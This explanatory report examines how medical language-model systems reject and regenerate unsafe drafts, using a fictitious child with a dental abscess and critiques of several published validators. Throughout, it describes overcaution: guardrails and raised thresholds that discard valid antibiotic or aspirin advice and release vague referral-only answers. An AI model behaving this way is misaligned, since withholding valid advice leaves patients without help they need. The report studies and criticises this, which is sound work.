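# Rejecting and Regenerating Unsafe Drafts in Medical Language Models: Safety Thresholds and the Loss of Valid Recommendations

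## What does it mean to reject and regenerate a medical answer?

Reject-and-regenerate is a safety technique for medical software built on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model writes a complete answer, a separate check scores it for safety, and the system shows it to the user only if the score reaches a set minimum. Otherwise, the system discards the answer and the model writes another. After a fixed number of failures, the system sends a stock reply, usually advice to contact a clinician.

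A draft is one complete answer from the model, before any check. The validator scores the draft. It can be a list of rules (such as no drug the patient is allergic to and no dose above the limit for the patient's weight), a trained classifier, a second language model, or some mixture of these. The safety score is the validator's number, with higher meaning safer, and the threshold, written τ (tau), is the minimum score for release. The fallback is the stock reply.

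Jamil, Kavak and colleagues (2026) give the basic rule for their Turkish-language medical model in *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support*. The user gets draft y if its safety score, Safe(y), is at least the threshold τ, and a revised or cautionary reply otherwise. A reject-and-regenerate loop adds further attempts before the system stops generating drafts.

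### A child with a dental abscess

A six-year-old has an infected tooth and a swollen cheek, and the child's dental record says "penicillin allergy". A parent asks a medical language model what treatment the child needs. *Knowledge-Guided Large Language Model for Automatic Pediatric Dental Record Understanding* (Han, Ge and Li, 2025) describes a system that discards and rewrites antibiotic suggestions that score too low. This example draws on that paper, but the child, the drafts and the scores below are fictitious.

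Judging whether a draft is valid or unsafe requires a reference standard. Here it is the American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry's *Use of Antibiotic Therapy*, revised in 2026. The swelling matters because the Academy sees no use for antibiotics when the infection is confined to the tooth or the area right around it, without fever or facial swelling. Once the face swells, antibiotics can help stop the spread, but only alongside drainage or extraction. Amoxicillin, a penicillin, is the first choice for children without an allergy. For those with one, the Academy suggests considering cephalosporins and describes azithromycin as one of the safest options, with a caution about heart rhythm at higher doses.

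The model's first draft recommends amoxicillin, 250 mg three times a day for five days. It also tells the parent to see a dentist today to have the tooth drained or extracted, and to go to an emergency department if the child has trouble breathing or swallowing. The dose is ordinary, and *Antibiotic Prescribing for Oro-Facial Infections in the Paediatric Outpatient*, a 2018 review, lists it for ages six to twelve. But the validator's allergy rule matches amoxicillin against the record, and the draft scores 0.20. The system discards the draft because its score is below the threshold τ, which is set at 0.80.

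The second draft keeps the advice about the dentist and the emergency department but replaces the drug with azithromycin, 200 mg once a day for three days. This regimen also comes from the review. The draft scores 0.91, and the parent reads it without learning that there was a first draft.

Whether a draft counts as "valid" depends on the standard used to judge it. *Antibiotic Options*, from the oral-health curriculum Smiles for Life, lists clindamycin for patients with a penicillin allergy, whereas the Academy warns of the drug's link to *Clostridioides difficile*, a serious bowel infection. A draft recommending clindamycin would therefore be valid by the first standard but doubtful by the second, and changing the standard would change a validator's error rate even if the validator stayed the same.

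The other is the allergy itself. About 10% of US patients report a penicillin allergy, but less than 1% of patients are truly allergic, according to the CDC's clinician page *Clinical Features of Penicillin Allergy*. Some patients were labeled allergic after a viral rash or an upset stomach. So the amoxicillin in the first draft might well have done this child no harm. The rejection was still correct by the reference standard, because the Academy advises against a suspected drug until testing confirms that it is safe, and the validator can use only the record.

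### Why a second draft can differ from the first

The model named two different drugs when asked the same question twice because chance affects every token it writes (a token is a word or a piece of a word). At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text.

Suppose, for illustration, that after the words "The child should take" a weak model assigns a probability of 55% to amoxicillin, 25% to azithromycin, 12% to cephalexin (a cephalosporin) and 8% to clindamycin. A little over half of all drafts would then start with amoxicillin, the wrong drug, and the dose and schedule that followed would usually be for amoxicillin too.

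A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice of each token is. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the probability of amoxicillin in the example rises from 55% to 78%. At T = 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the loop would get amoxicillin on every attempt unless the prompt changed, such as by adding a note on why the last draft failed. A low temperature makes a system more predictable, which clinicians may want, but it also makes retrying less useful.

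Even temperature zero does not guarantee identical drafts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the remaining variation mostly to the way servers group requests from different users into batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different result, which can change the model's choice between two tokens with nearly equal scores. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user cannot control.

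Repeated drafts can differ in substance as well as wording. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment*, tested seven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, through two commercial routes each. Each of the fourteen deployments received the same 70 prompts about blood glucose meters, five times a day on two days, with the most deterministic settings it would accept. All fourteen returned differing output for at least one prompt, and twelve changed a verdict, for example from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". Wording varied far more than verdicts. Within one day, Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's own interface varied its text on all 70 prompts and its verdict on 11. The task was checking documents, so the rates may not apply to advice for patients.

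The substance of answers seems even more consistent for general health questions. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested the two models on 15 public questions about H5N1 bird flu, running each prompt 30 times, and found average agreement in meaning of 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rejecting and regenerating drafts like these would mostly produce the same content in new words.

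Orders and prescriptions look less stable, at least from small models. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 50 tasks in a test version of a hospital record system, running each task five times with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, the model placed an order in at least one run of 43 tasks. In 28 of those 43, clinical content such as the dose or the test differed between runs, and in 26, some runs placed an order while others placed none. At a temperature near zero, the model placed orders in only 21 tasks, and the clinical content never differed between runs that placed an order. Llama-3.1-8B is far weaker than the models in service in late 2026, so these results are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

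The validator's scores can also vary between runs if it is a language model. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) ran a medication-review system ten times per patient on identical inputs, and the outputs were highly consistent for only 27 of 190 patients. The language model that graded those reviews was much more consistent, with minimal variation for 167 of 200 patients. For some of the others, the same draft could score 0.79 on one run and 0.81 on the next, and with τ at 0.80 that difference determines what the patient sees.

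### Counting what the validator gets right and wrong

A draft is either valid or unsafe, and the validator either releases or blocks it, so there are four possible outcomes. The table lists them with illustrative counts for 100 drafts, 80 valid and 20 unsafe.

| | Released | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Valid draft (azithromycin at a suitable dose) | Valid released: 68 | Valid blocked: 12 |
| Unsafe draft (amoxicillin despite the allergy) | Unsafe released: 2 | Unsafe blocked: 18 |

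A false rejection is a valid draft, or a valid recommendation within one, that the validator blocks. Here the false rejection rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. An unsafe release is an unsafe draft that reaches the user. The two unsafe releases here are 10% of the 20 unsafe drafts, but about 3% of the 70 answers that users see. Both figures are legitimate, so a reader comparing two systems has to check which one each developer reports.

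The detection rate is the share of faulty drafts that the validator flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. It does not measure how often the validator rejects drafts that are fine. Of the 30 drafts this validator rejected, 12 were fine, so 40% of its rejections were mistakes.

Many papers call the validator's detection rate its "recall", but in this report recall always means the share of all valid recommendations for a case that reach the user. A validator that blocked every draft would have a perfect detection rate, while recall would fall to the share of those recommendations that the fallback contained.

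Recall needs a list of what the patient should have been told. For the child with the abscess, the Academy's guidance supports at least four items:

- prompt dental treatment to drain the infection or extract the tooth
- a non-penicillin antibiotic at an adequate dose for a child
- emergency care if signs such as trouble breathing or swallowing appear
- referral for allergy testing, to find out whether the label is right

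The azithromycin draft covers the first three items, so its recall is 75%. A fallback that reads "please contact a dentist" covers at most one, for a recall of at most 25%. The rejected amoxicillin draft also contained two good items, the emergency signs and the advice to see a dentist, which were discarded along with the bad one. If every later draft had also failed, the parent would have lost advice that the validator had not flagged.

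Expert panels can draw up such lists on a larger scale. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had three board-certified physicians rate every plausible action in a case from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more means a good answer should include the action, 3 or less means it should not, and scores in between are equivocal. Wu and colleagues also weight the actions by the harm at stake. The simple count above lacks this weighting, so it penalizes forgetting the allergy referral as much as forgetting to drain the abscess.

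### How withholding can harm

Most safety checks test for errors in the text. A reply that names no drug can't give an excessive dose or conflict with an allergy, so it passes nearly all of these checks. But the child's face is still swollen, and a parent told on a Friday evening only to contact a dentist may not know to look for fever, difficulty swallowing or difficulty breathing, which the Academy treats as grounds for emergency treatment.

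The fallback can still be a good reply. If a dentist can see the child within the hour, it does the family very little harm and is surely better than a wrong prescription. The harm depends on what the patient can do next, which a validator that scores only the text cannot take into account. Researchers have begun to measure this harm. A "Do Nothing" reference carried potential for severe harm in 37% of the specialist-consultation cases that Wu and colleagues studied, and *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scores harm from omission separately from harm from wrong advice.

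Now suppose the developers of the dental system raise τ from 0.80 to 0.95 as a precaution. The azithromycin draft scored 0.91, perhaps because the validator took off a few points for the heart-rhythm caution, so it no longer passes. The model writes a third draft with cephalexin, which scores 0.88 because a cautious rule marks down cephalosporins as chemical relatives of penicillin. The fourth draft tells the parent to see a dentist soon and mentions no drug. It scores 0.99, so the system sends it to the parent.

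The final answer omits two valid antibiotic recommendations, but the system recorded a success because a draft passed, the fallback wasn't needed and nothing unsafe reached the family. The retries contributed to this loss by giving the model more chances to write an answer with too little content to be rejected. At the old threshold, a retry turned a dangerous draft into a useful one.

Raising the threshold can lose valid recommendations when the safety score doesn't reliably separate good drafts from bad ones. Regenerating can recover them if the new draft differs from the rejected one in the part that matters.

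## How do published medical systems score, reject and rewrite drafts?

After a validator rejects a draft, the system can do one of three things. It can run the model again on the same prompt and rely on chance for a better draft (blind resampling). It can give the model feedback on what was wrong and request a corrected version (rewriting with feedback). Or it can discard the draft and send a cautious text instead (replacement).

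For the child with the abscess, blind resampling would produce amoxicillin again a little more than half the time, given the illustrative probabilities used earlier. Feedback such as "this child has a recorded penicillin allergy" would make amoxicillin much less likely. Replacement would give the parent a safe reply at once, but that reply probably wouldn't include an antibiotic.

Developers don't always separate rejecting a draft from rewriting it. *MedVAL* (2025), a method for checking medical text with language models, grades text on four levels of risk, and its instruction for the highest level is "Discard, regenerate, or escalate for expert review". A patient could get a very different answer depending on which of these actions is chosen.

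The evidence in this area is generally weak. *Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine*, a systematic review from February 2026, sorted 21 studies by how far a system's medical-knowledge component can override or veto the language model. The reviewers rated all 21 at high risk of bias, mainly because of problems in the analysis. The papers below also call for caution, and in several of them the published numbers are inconsistent.

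### Blind resampling of antibiotic suggestions

Han and colleagues' dental system, which the abscess example draws on, comes closest to blind resampling. It extracts the diagnosis, the severity of the infection and any earlier antibiotics from the child's record. It then retrieves guideline passages and facts from a knowledge graph, a network of about 1,200 medical items joined by 5,600 links, which covers dosing rules and contraindications (reasons not to give a drug). The language model uses this material to propose a drug, dose and duration.

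The validator combines fixed rules with a trained classifier. It scores the proposal for dose, allergies and drug interactions, then adds the three scores with weights:

safety score = w₁ × dose score + w₂ × allergy score + w₃ × interaction score

If the total is below τ, the system rejects the proposal and generates another. Han and colleagues don't describe giving the model any feedback on which score was low, so this looks like blind resampling, although they don't use the term.

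Training also penalizes the model for suggestions with low safety scores, so it can learn to avoid some unsafe ones before the check runs.

The data came from about 32,000 dental visits, of which about 7,200 had high-quality prescription histories. Han and colleagues kept 15% of the data for testing, so the test set would include roughly 1,100 of those histories if they were spread evenly across the data. They compared the full system with a Llama-2 model tuned on clinical text and with versions of the system that each lacked one component.

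| Version | Contraindication violations | Dosage errors | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 baseline | 8.4% | 4.8% | 71.6% |
| Without the knowledge graph | 8.3% | 4.7% | 73.1% |
| Without retrieval | 6.7% | 3.6% | 74.8% |
| Without the safety module | 5.8% | 2.9% | 76.4% |
| Full system | 4.2% | 1.9% | 78.2% |

Han and colleagues report that their system halves unsafe suggestions, from 8.4% to 4.2%. Without the safety module, the rate was 5.8%, so the module accounts for only 1.6 of the 4.2 percentage points of improvement, or about 38%. They write that dosage and contraindication errors "nearly double" without the module, but in their table the increases are about 53% and 38%.

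Removing the knowledge graph nearly doubles the violations. It isn't clear how much of that increase is due to the validator, though, because the safety score also uses facts from the graph. Without the graph, the model may write worse proposals and the validator may get worse at catching them.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's first choice of drug, dose and duration was correct, presumably meaning it matched the recorded prescription. The safety module raised it from 76.4% to 78.2%. This is mildly reassuring, because a validator that rejected many correct prescriptions without recovering them should have lowered accuracy. But the measure counts only one answer per case as correct, and the paper doesn't explain how it counts cases in which no proposal passed validation.

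It's also odd that 4.2% of suggestions still violated a contraindication after a check designed to catch them. Perhaps τ was low, or a good dose score offset an allergy conflict in the weighted sum. Some records may have lacked the relevant facts, and Han and colleagues concede that their system is poor at noticing missing information. The loop may also have run out of attempts and released a proposal that had failed the check.

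The paper doesn't give the details needed to choose between these explanations. It omits:

- the value of τ and the three weights
- the maximum number of retries
- the share of proposals that the validator rejected
- the fallback
- recall

The rejection rate may be the most serious omission. If the check, and not the training penalty, accounts for the whole fall in violations from 5.8% to 4.2%, the validator must have rejected at least 16 proposals in every 1,000. The published figures are also compatible with 300 rejections in every 1,000. Without the safety module, at most 87 proposals in 1,000 had a contraindication violation or a dosage error, so at least 213 of those 300 rejected proposals would have had neither problem.

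### Rewriting with feedback

Nasarian, Neog and colleagues (2026), in *CareGuardAI*, describe a more elaborate system for answering patients' questions. It works in four steps:

1. A small model, Phi-3.5-mini, sorts the question into one of six risk categories, such as a request for a prescription, and checks for signs of vulnerability such as pregnancy. It can ask the patient multiple-choice questions if something important is missing. This component, the controller, then issues instructions such as "do not prescribe".
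2. GPT-4o-mini writes a draft under those instructions.
3. Two evaluators, both running Llama-3.1-8B, score the draft from 1 to 5. One scores clinical risk, where 1 means minimal and 5 means life-threatening. The other scores the risk that the draft contains false or illogical claims.
4. If both scores are 2 or lower, the patient gets the draft. Otherwise GPT-4o-mini receives the evaluators' objections and writes a new version, for up to three rounds.

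The score is reversed here, so a higher number means more risk and a draft must stay at or below the limit.

Nasarian and colleagues ran the system on three sets of test questions: 466 from PatientSafeBench, 450 from MedSafetyBench and 200 from MedHallu. The first two contain questions meant to provoke unsafe answers, and the third tests for false medical claims. The system blocked 1.3%, 0.2% and 0.5% of the questions in these sets, respectively, or eight of 1,116 in total.

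The rewriting loop rarely ran, so this result is weak evidence that the added safety comes with little loss. The loop rewrote drafts for one PatientSafeBench question (0.2%) and five MedSafetyBench questions (1.1%). For the 200 MedHallu questions, the paper reports 0.1% in one table, which is less than one question, and 0.5% in another. The main test therefore contains about seven examples of rewriting.

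The PatientSafeBench figures are also hard to reconcile with the design. A draft is supposed to get up to three rewrites before the system blocks it, yet the system blocked six questions and rewrote the answer to only one. Elsewhere in the paper, the system appears to block drafts that score 5 on either scale without rewriting them, which might explain the discrepancy.

Most of the improvement came from the controller, before any evaluation took place. On PatientSafeBench, the controller's instructions cut the rate of safety violations from 19.7% to 2.8%. The rate fell from 57.7% to 11.3% for prescription requests and from 30.3% to zero for overconfident diagnoses.

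This is an improvement if the missing advice was dangerous. However, Nasarian and colleagues count diagnosing or prescribing without proper context as a violation, and declining such requests as compliance, so a model instructed not to prescribe will do well on both measures. The block rate is also a very poor measure of lost advice, because a validator can't block a recommendation that the model never wrote.

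The problem appears in the paper's lead example, in which a woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. Without the guardrails, GPT-4o-mini advises her to ask her healthcare provider, mentions that low-dose aspirin may be recommended for women at risk of preeclampsia (a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy), and warns against regular or high doses. Nasarian and colleagues give this answer a clinical risk of 4 because, in their view, it prescribes medication. With the guardrails, the answer refers her to her obstetrician or midwife and adds only that aspirin has some uses and risks.

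Yet the guidelines they cite recommend aspirin for patients with certain risk factors, including chronic hypertension, diabetes and previous preeclampsia. The unguarded answer would have been useful to a woman with one of these, and it also told her to check with a professional first, so the score of 4 looks like a false rejection in her case. Nasarian and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their system may be too conservative when the risk is low.

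Rewrites can lose content in the same way. To demonstrate the loop, Nasarian and colleagues planted bad drafts and published the corrected versions. In one example, a parent asks what to give a child with a fever of 101°F. The planted draft gives fixed doses of acetaminophen and ibuprofen even though the child's age and weight are unknown, and it scores 4 on both scales. The rewrite advises consulting a professional and notes that over-the-counter medicines may help, depending on age and weight. It scores 2 and 1, so the system sends it to the parent.

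Removing the doses was right, but the rewrite doesn't include a question about the child's weight or a list of signs that mean a parent should take the child to the hospital. The release rule doesn't reward adding either. Another rewrite seems to have lost nothing useful by replacing dubious statistics about vitamin D with the sensible point that the need for supplements varies from person to person.

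The scores are also very close to the limit. In a separate test of the clinical-risk evaluator on MedSafetyBench, the average score was 1.98, with two replies at 3 and none higher. This implies that only about 11 of the 450 replies scored 1 and nearly all the others scored 2. Lowering the limit to 1, the smallest reduction a five-level scale allows, would therefore reject about 98% of the replies.

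The success rates also warrant caution because they measure the share of answers that the system's own evaluators accepted. Nasarian and colleagues report that 98.7% to 99.5% of answers, depending on the test set, were fit for release (99.8% on MedSafetyBench). But when they separately tested the evaluator that checks for false claims, its AUROC was 77%, which means it would rate a false answer as riskier than a true one about 77% of the time. That isn't accurate enough to establish that 99.5% of answers are free of false claims.

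Another experiment on MedHallu removed components one at a time. Without the controller, the system blocked 61% of questions and rewrote none, although the design calls for rewriting. With the controller and only the check for false claims, 60.5% of questions needed a rewrite. With the controller and both the false-claim and clinical-risk checks, only 0.5% did. An extra check can't make more first drafts pass, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

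### How much the loop has to do

The loop mattered much more in an earlier system that had no controller. *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops* (Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested two models, DeepSeek R1 and Med-PaLM, on 900 adversarial prompts from MedSafetyBench. Llama 3.1 counted violations of the American Medical Association's nine ethical principles, and Phi-4 rated clinical risk from 1 to 5. A draft passed if it had at most two violations and a risk rating of at most 2. Otherwise, the model received a short revision plan, for up to five rounds.

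Only 28% of DeepSeek R1's first drafts and 23% of Med-PaLM's passed. By the end of the loop, 94.2% of DeepSeek R1's drafts had passed, after an average of 2.34 rounds, and 91.8% of Med-PaLM's had passed, after an average of 2.67.

By comparison, GPT-4o-mini with no guardrails passed Nasarian and colleagues' evaluators on 86.7% of their MedSafetyBench questions. The two papers used different models to write the drafts and different models to judge them, and only one paper scored ethics, so it's impossible to tell which difference matters most. But a rejection rate depends on both the model and the validator, and is likely to change if a developer changes either one.

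Ghafoor and colleagues define risk level 1 as information with no actionable medical guidance. Revision raised the share of answers at that level from 12% to 67% for DeepSeek R1 and from 10% to 64% for Med-PaLM. The loop made the guidance safer, but by this definition most of the revised answers contained no actionable guidance.

That may often have been the right outcome for these prompts, since many are requests for advice that no doctor should give. Ghafoor and colleagues did not test the same loop on ordinary questions, where it could do real damage. They note that for the prompts that never passed, it was generally hard to rewrite the answer safely without making it too vague or refusing.

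Ghafoor and colleagues' figures are also inconsistent. Their table of rounds shows 18 DeepSeek R1 prompts reaching the fifth round, yet 52 prompts supposedly failed after all five. The rows add up to all 900 prompts without counting the failures, and they imply an average of 2.10 rounds, not the reported 2.34. The evaluators are also language models, and nobody checked their judgments against those of clinicians, a limitation that Ghafoor and colleagues acknowledge.

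### Feedback about a single fact

The loop in *Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) checks only whether regulators have banned or withdrawn the recommended drug, so its feedback is much narrower than a list of ethical and clinical objections. The system extracts the drug's name from the draft and searches the web for its regulatory status. If the drug fails the check, the system adds it to a list of banned drugs and gives the model that list for its next attempt. The model gets up to three retries. If they all fail, the system replies that it can't find a safe recommendation.

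The validator returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so it has no numerical threshold. The feedback is almost as precise as possible and should stop the model from proposing the same drug again.

Osama and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 3, GPT-OSS and Falcon 3 families on 103 multiple-choice questions. In each question, the most plausible answer was a drug that regulators had since withdrawn, banned or given a black box warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label. By the paper's count, 90–99% of recommendations were unsafe without the loop and 36–41% with it. That is a large improvement, but the loop was designed for this problem and still left more than a third of answers unsafe.

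The test can't show whether the loop also discards good advice, because almost none of the questions has a safe correct answer. A refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer loses a quarter of a point, so a system that refused every question would get close to the best achievable score. The black box warnings make this worse, since a drug with such a warning can still be the right choice for some patients.

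Google's g-AMIE, which interviews patients before a doctor takes over, is designed to withhold advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a validator that screens every message for a diagnosis or treatment recommendation meant for that patient. If the validator finds one, it rewrites the message, with at most three attempts per turn to keep the conversation moving. The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

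Of 60 simulated consultations with actors, 90.0% contained no individualized advice. Under the same rule, the figure was 91.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 71.7% for primary care physicians.

In this design, the withheld advice can still reach the patient. After the interview, the system drafts a diagnosis and a plan, and a physician edits them and decides whether to send them to the patient. The physicians approved the message, often after editing, in 93.3% of the scenarios. The patient waits longer but usually gets an answer, without having to find a clinician as they would if a chatbot ended with "please consult a clinician."

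### Replacing the draft

TurkishMedLLM, a Turkish model by Jamil and colleagues, immediately replaces a draft that scores below the threshold τ with a revised or cautionary text. It is a version of the small open model Qwen3-8B and writes answers using passages retrieved from hospital articles. The validator checks whether those passages support the draft, whether it contains unsupported diagnoses or doses, whether it admits uncertainty appropriately, and whether it refers patients who need a referral. For symptoms such as chest pain or signs of a stroke, emergency advice takes priority over everything else.

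Jamil and colleagues don't give the value of τ or the share of answers that the rule replaced. They report that a "safety-aware" version of the system scored 0.93 for safety, compared with 0.89 without that feature. The feature was a set of instructions in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test the replacement rule.

They also report a clinical caution score of 0.93. Its five criteria reward avoiding unsupported diagnoses and doses, expressing uncertainty, referring patients to professionals and escalating emergencies. A model would therefore score very well if it referred every patient to a doctor and sent emergencies to the hospital.

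A medical expert rated 100 answers for reliability, and the paper prints ten of them. Seven received full marks and three received four out of five. The expert judged those three safe or suitably cautious but wanted more in them: other possible causes of a headache, advice on repeating a blood-pressure measurement and on warning signs, and the tests for kidney disease. Ten selected examples can't establish a rate, and nobody knows whether the replacement rule affected any of these answers. Still, the faults the expert found were omissions, which the caution score isn't designed to detect.

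A clinician reviews each TurkishMedLLM answer before a diabetes app sends it to the patient, and can add what is missing. The model can therefore use a more cautious rule than a chatbot that answers patients directly.

Replacing a draft also suits systems in which a retry would change little. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (November 2026) describes a hospital bedside system that writes three-sentence summaries of a patient's data. The model runs at a temperature of 0.2, so a second draft would probably resemble the first. A filter rejects any summary containing a number not traceable to the input, and a summary in the wrong format triggers a fallback. The filter catches invented numbers but not misinterpretations of real ones.

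### When every attempt fails

Systems that retry also need a rule for what to do when the last attempt fails. The table shows what systems that reject or replace whole answers do in that case.

| System | Further attempts | What the user gets if none passes | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Nasarian and colleagues | Up to 3 | A refusal or the last draft (the paper gives both) | 0.2% to 1.3% |
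| Ghafoor and colleagues | Up to 5 rounds | The last draft, labeled "non convergent" | 5.8% and 8.2% |
| Osama and colleagues | Up to 3 | A refusal | 59% to 64% (calculated from the scores; includes earlier refusals) |
| Jamil and colleagues | None described | A revised or cautionary text | Not stated |

Nasarian and colleagues' paper gives contradictory accounts of what happens when an answer is still unsafe after three rounds. In the main text, the system blocks the answer and advises the patient to consult a professional, but in the algorithm it returns the last draft and routes it to a "fallback or escalation protocol". Showing the patient only the refusal could withhold valid advice in the draft, while showing the draft could expose the patient to unsafe advice. A programmer building the system from this paper would have to guess which behavior was intended.

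Another gap is that the algorithm can return a draft that no evaluator has scored. In each round, the evaluators score the current draft, and if it fails, the model writes a new one. After the third failure, the loop ends as soon as the model has written the new draft. The algorithm of Ghafoor and colleagues has the same structure with five rounds. One more scoring step at the end would show whether the final draft is fine or worse than the one before.

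Patients can still get a useful answer when a draft is blocked. One of Nasarian and colleagues' planted drafts claims that apple cider vinegar can reverse diabetes. The system blocks it and instead tells the patient that there is no scientific evidence for such a cure and that a professional should advise on treatment, which fully answers the question. The parent of the child with a fever learned less from an answer that the paper counts as released.

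## How does this differ from constraining the text as it is written?

Han and colleagues call their loop a "constrained decoding strategy". Decoding is the step in which software turns a model's probabilities into text, and constrained decoding, strictly speaking, limits which token can come next. Their system checks finished proposals, so the term fits only if it is used loosely for any check on a model's output.

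*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the strict version. After each token, a program called a parser finds which tokens can come next under a set of formal rules. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and picks from the allowed tokens. Engineers call this masking and use it mainly to guarantee correct form in output such as computer code or database queries.

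Masking requires access to the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI's commercial service didn't offer when that paper came out. A reject-and-regenerate loop needs only the finished text, so a developer can build one around any model. The two methods can give different answers even when they enforce the same rule on the same model.

### What rejection does to the odds

Suppose that a fixed rule passes or fails each draft, and that the model writes every draft independently from the same prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes draft y, and let P(pass) be the combined probability of all the drafts that would pass. The loop releases a passing draft y on the first attempt with probability p(y). To release it on the second, the first attempt must fail, so the probability is (1 − P(pass)) × p(y). The third attempt adds another factor of 1 − P(pass), and so on. The sum over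 all attempts is

p(y given pass) = p(y) / P(pass)

for every passing y, and zero for every failing one.

The loop removes failing drafts and raises the probability of each passing draft by the same factor. If the model writes azithromycin drafts three times as often as cephalexin drafts, and both pass, the user is still three times as likely to get azithromycin. Limiting the loop to K attempts keeps these proportions but adds a (1 − P(pass))ᴷ chance that the user gets the fallback. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) gives the same result for accepted drafts and adds that nothing guarantees how many drafts will be rejected first. Without a limit, the average number of drafts is 1/P(pass).

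The loop therefore doesn't favor better drafts among those that pass. With τ at 0.80, a draft that scores 0.81 gets the same boost as one that scores 0.99.

The formula fails if the system gives the model feedback, as in the loops of Nasarian, Ghafoor and Osama and their colleagues, because the second draft comes from a different prompt. If the validator's scores vary between runs, the formula changes slightly, and the chance of releasing draft y is proportional to p(y) times the probability that y passes.

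### One ban, two results

Consider another child, who has no penicillin allergy, and a rule that bans amoxicillin-clavulanate. This combination of drugs is one of Han and colleagues' examples of an inappropriate choice, in their case for mild infections. Suppose that the model starts its recommendation with "amoxicillin" with probability 0.7 and with "clindamycin" with probability 0.3. After "amoxicillin", it adds "clavulanate" with probability 0.9. (These numbers are invented, and each drug name counts as one token.)

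The model therefore writes the banned combination 63% of the time (0.7 × 0.9), amoxicillin alone 7% of the time and clindamycin 30% of the time, so 37% of drafts pass. With whole-answer rejection, 19% of final answers (0.07/0.37) are amoxicillin alone. With masking, both drugs are still allowed at the first token, so the model picks amoxicillin 70% of the time. The software then blocks "clavulanate", and the answer ends with amoxicillin alone.

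| Recommendation | Model with no rule | Whole-answer rejection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoxicillin-clavulanate | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Amoxicillin alone | 7% | 19% | 70% |
| Clindamycin | 30% | 81% | 30% |

Neither figure shows which drug is right for the patient. The American Academy of Pediatric Dentistry prefers amoxicillin for children without an allergy, so masking would do better here by that standard. But the model may have favored the combination because plain amoxicillin failed last month, according to the record. With masking, the model would then usually recommend the drug that had already failed.

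Masking fails to reproduce the model's own preferences because it checks only whether a token is allowed so far. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, derive the correction, which multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model will finish a valid text after writing it. The products are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for amoxicillin and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for clindamycin. Scaled to sum to 1, they restore the 19% and 81%.

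In real text, nobody can compute that chance exactly, because it depends on every possible continuation. Özgü and colleagues estimate it with a small model trained on 1,000 sample outputs. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself with the mask switched on, rewarding it for good complete outputs.

The size of the distortion varies a lot. Özgü and colleagues tested masking with Mistral-7B on 14 small grammars for logical formulas and measured KL divergence, which is zero when masking preserves the model's relative probabilities for valid outputs and rises as it distorts them. The results ranged from 0.006 to 0.522. The antibiotic example works out at about 0.56, higher than any of the 14, none of which involved medical text.

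A sampler can also keep the loop's exact proportions while rejecting fewer drafts. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, record each dead end the model reaches and subtract its probability from later draws. In the antibiotic example, after one rejected draft of amoxicillin-clavulanate, the next draft would be certain to pass, and it would still be clindamycin 81% of the time.

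### Banning words

A medical system with a rule about individual words comes from Atri, Shin and Hartvigsen (2025), in *Continually Self-Improving Language Models for Bariatric Surgery Question—Answering*. It answers patients' questions about weight-loss surgery and looks up new medical evidence when the model seems unsure. For safety, it uses what they call constrained decoding:

safe answer = the answer r with the highest value of p(r given the question) × φ(r₁) × φ(r₂) × …

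Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. The factor φ is 1 for an acceptable token and 0 for one containing a word on a list of terms "deemed speculative or unsafe in a clinical context", so a single banned word makes the whole product zero.

Read literally, the formula selects the most probable complete answer with no banned word. In the antibiotic example, it would always choose clindamycin, since 30% is higher than 7%. Software that masked the banned token and always took the most likely remaining one would choose amoxicillin instead. Atri and colleagues don't explain how their system searches for the best answer, so it's unclear which behavior a programmer should expect.

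A larger problem is banning speculative words at all. Medical evidence is often uncertain, and words such as "may" and "suggests" convey that uncertainty to the patient. Suppose a model continues "Pregnancy after this surgery…" with "may affect" 70% of the time, "affects" 20% and "does not affect" 10%. If the software bans "may", no patient sees the hedged answer, which was the most accurate. Instead, two-thirds read that pregnancy affects their results and one-third read that it doesn't. Whole-answer rejection with the same word list would do no better, because it would discard every hedged draft.

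One of the system's published answers, on pregnancy after weight-loss surgery, contains "may affect", "studies suggest" and "still debated". Either these phrases weren't on the list of banned words or the ban didn't work as described. The patient was better off with the hedging left in. Jamil and colleagues' Turkish system has the opposite rule, and its validator checks that a draft expresses uncertainty where appropriate.

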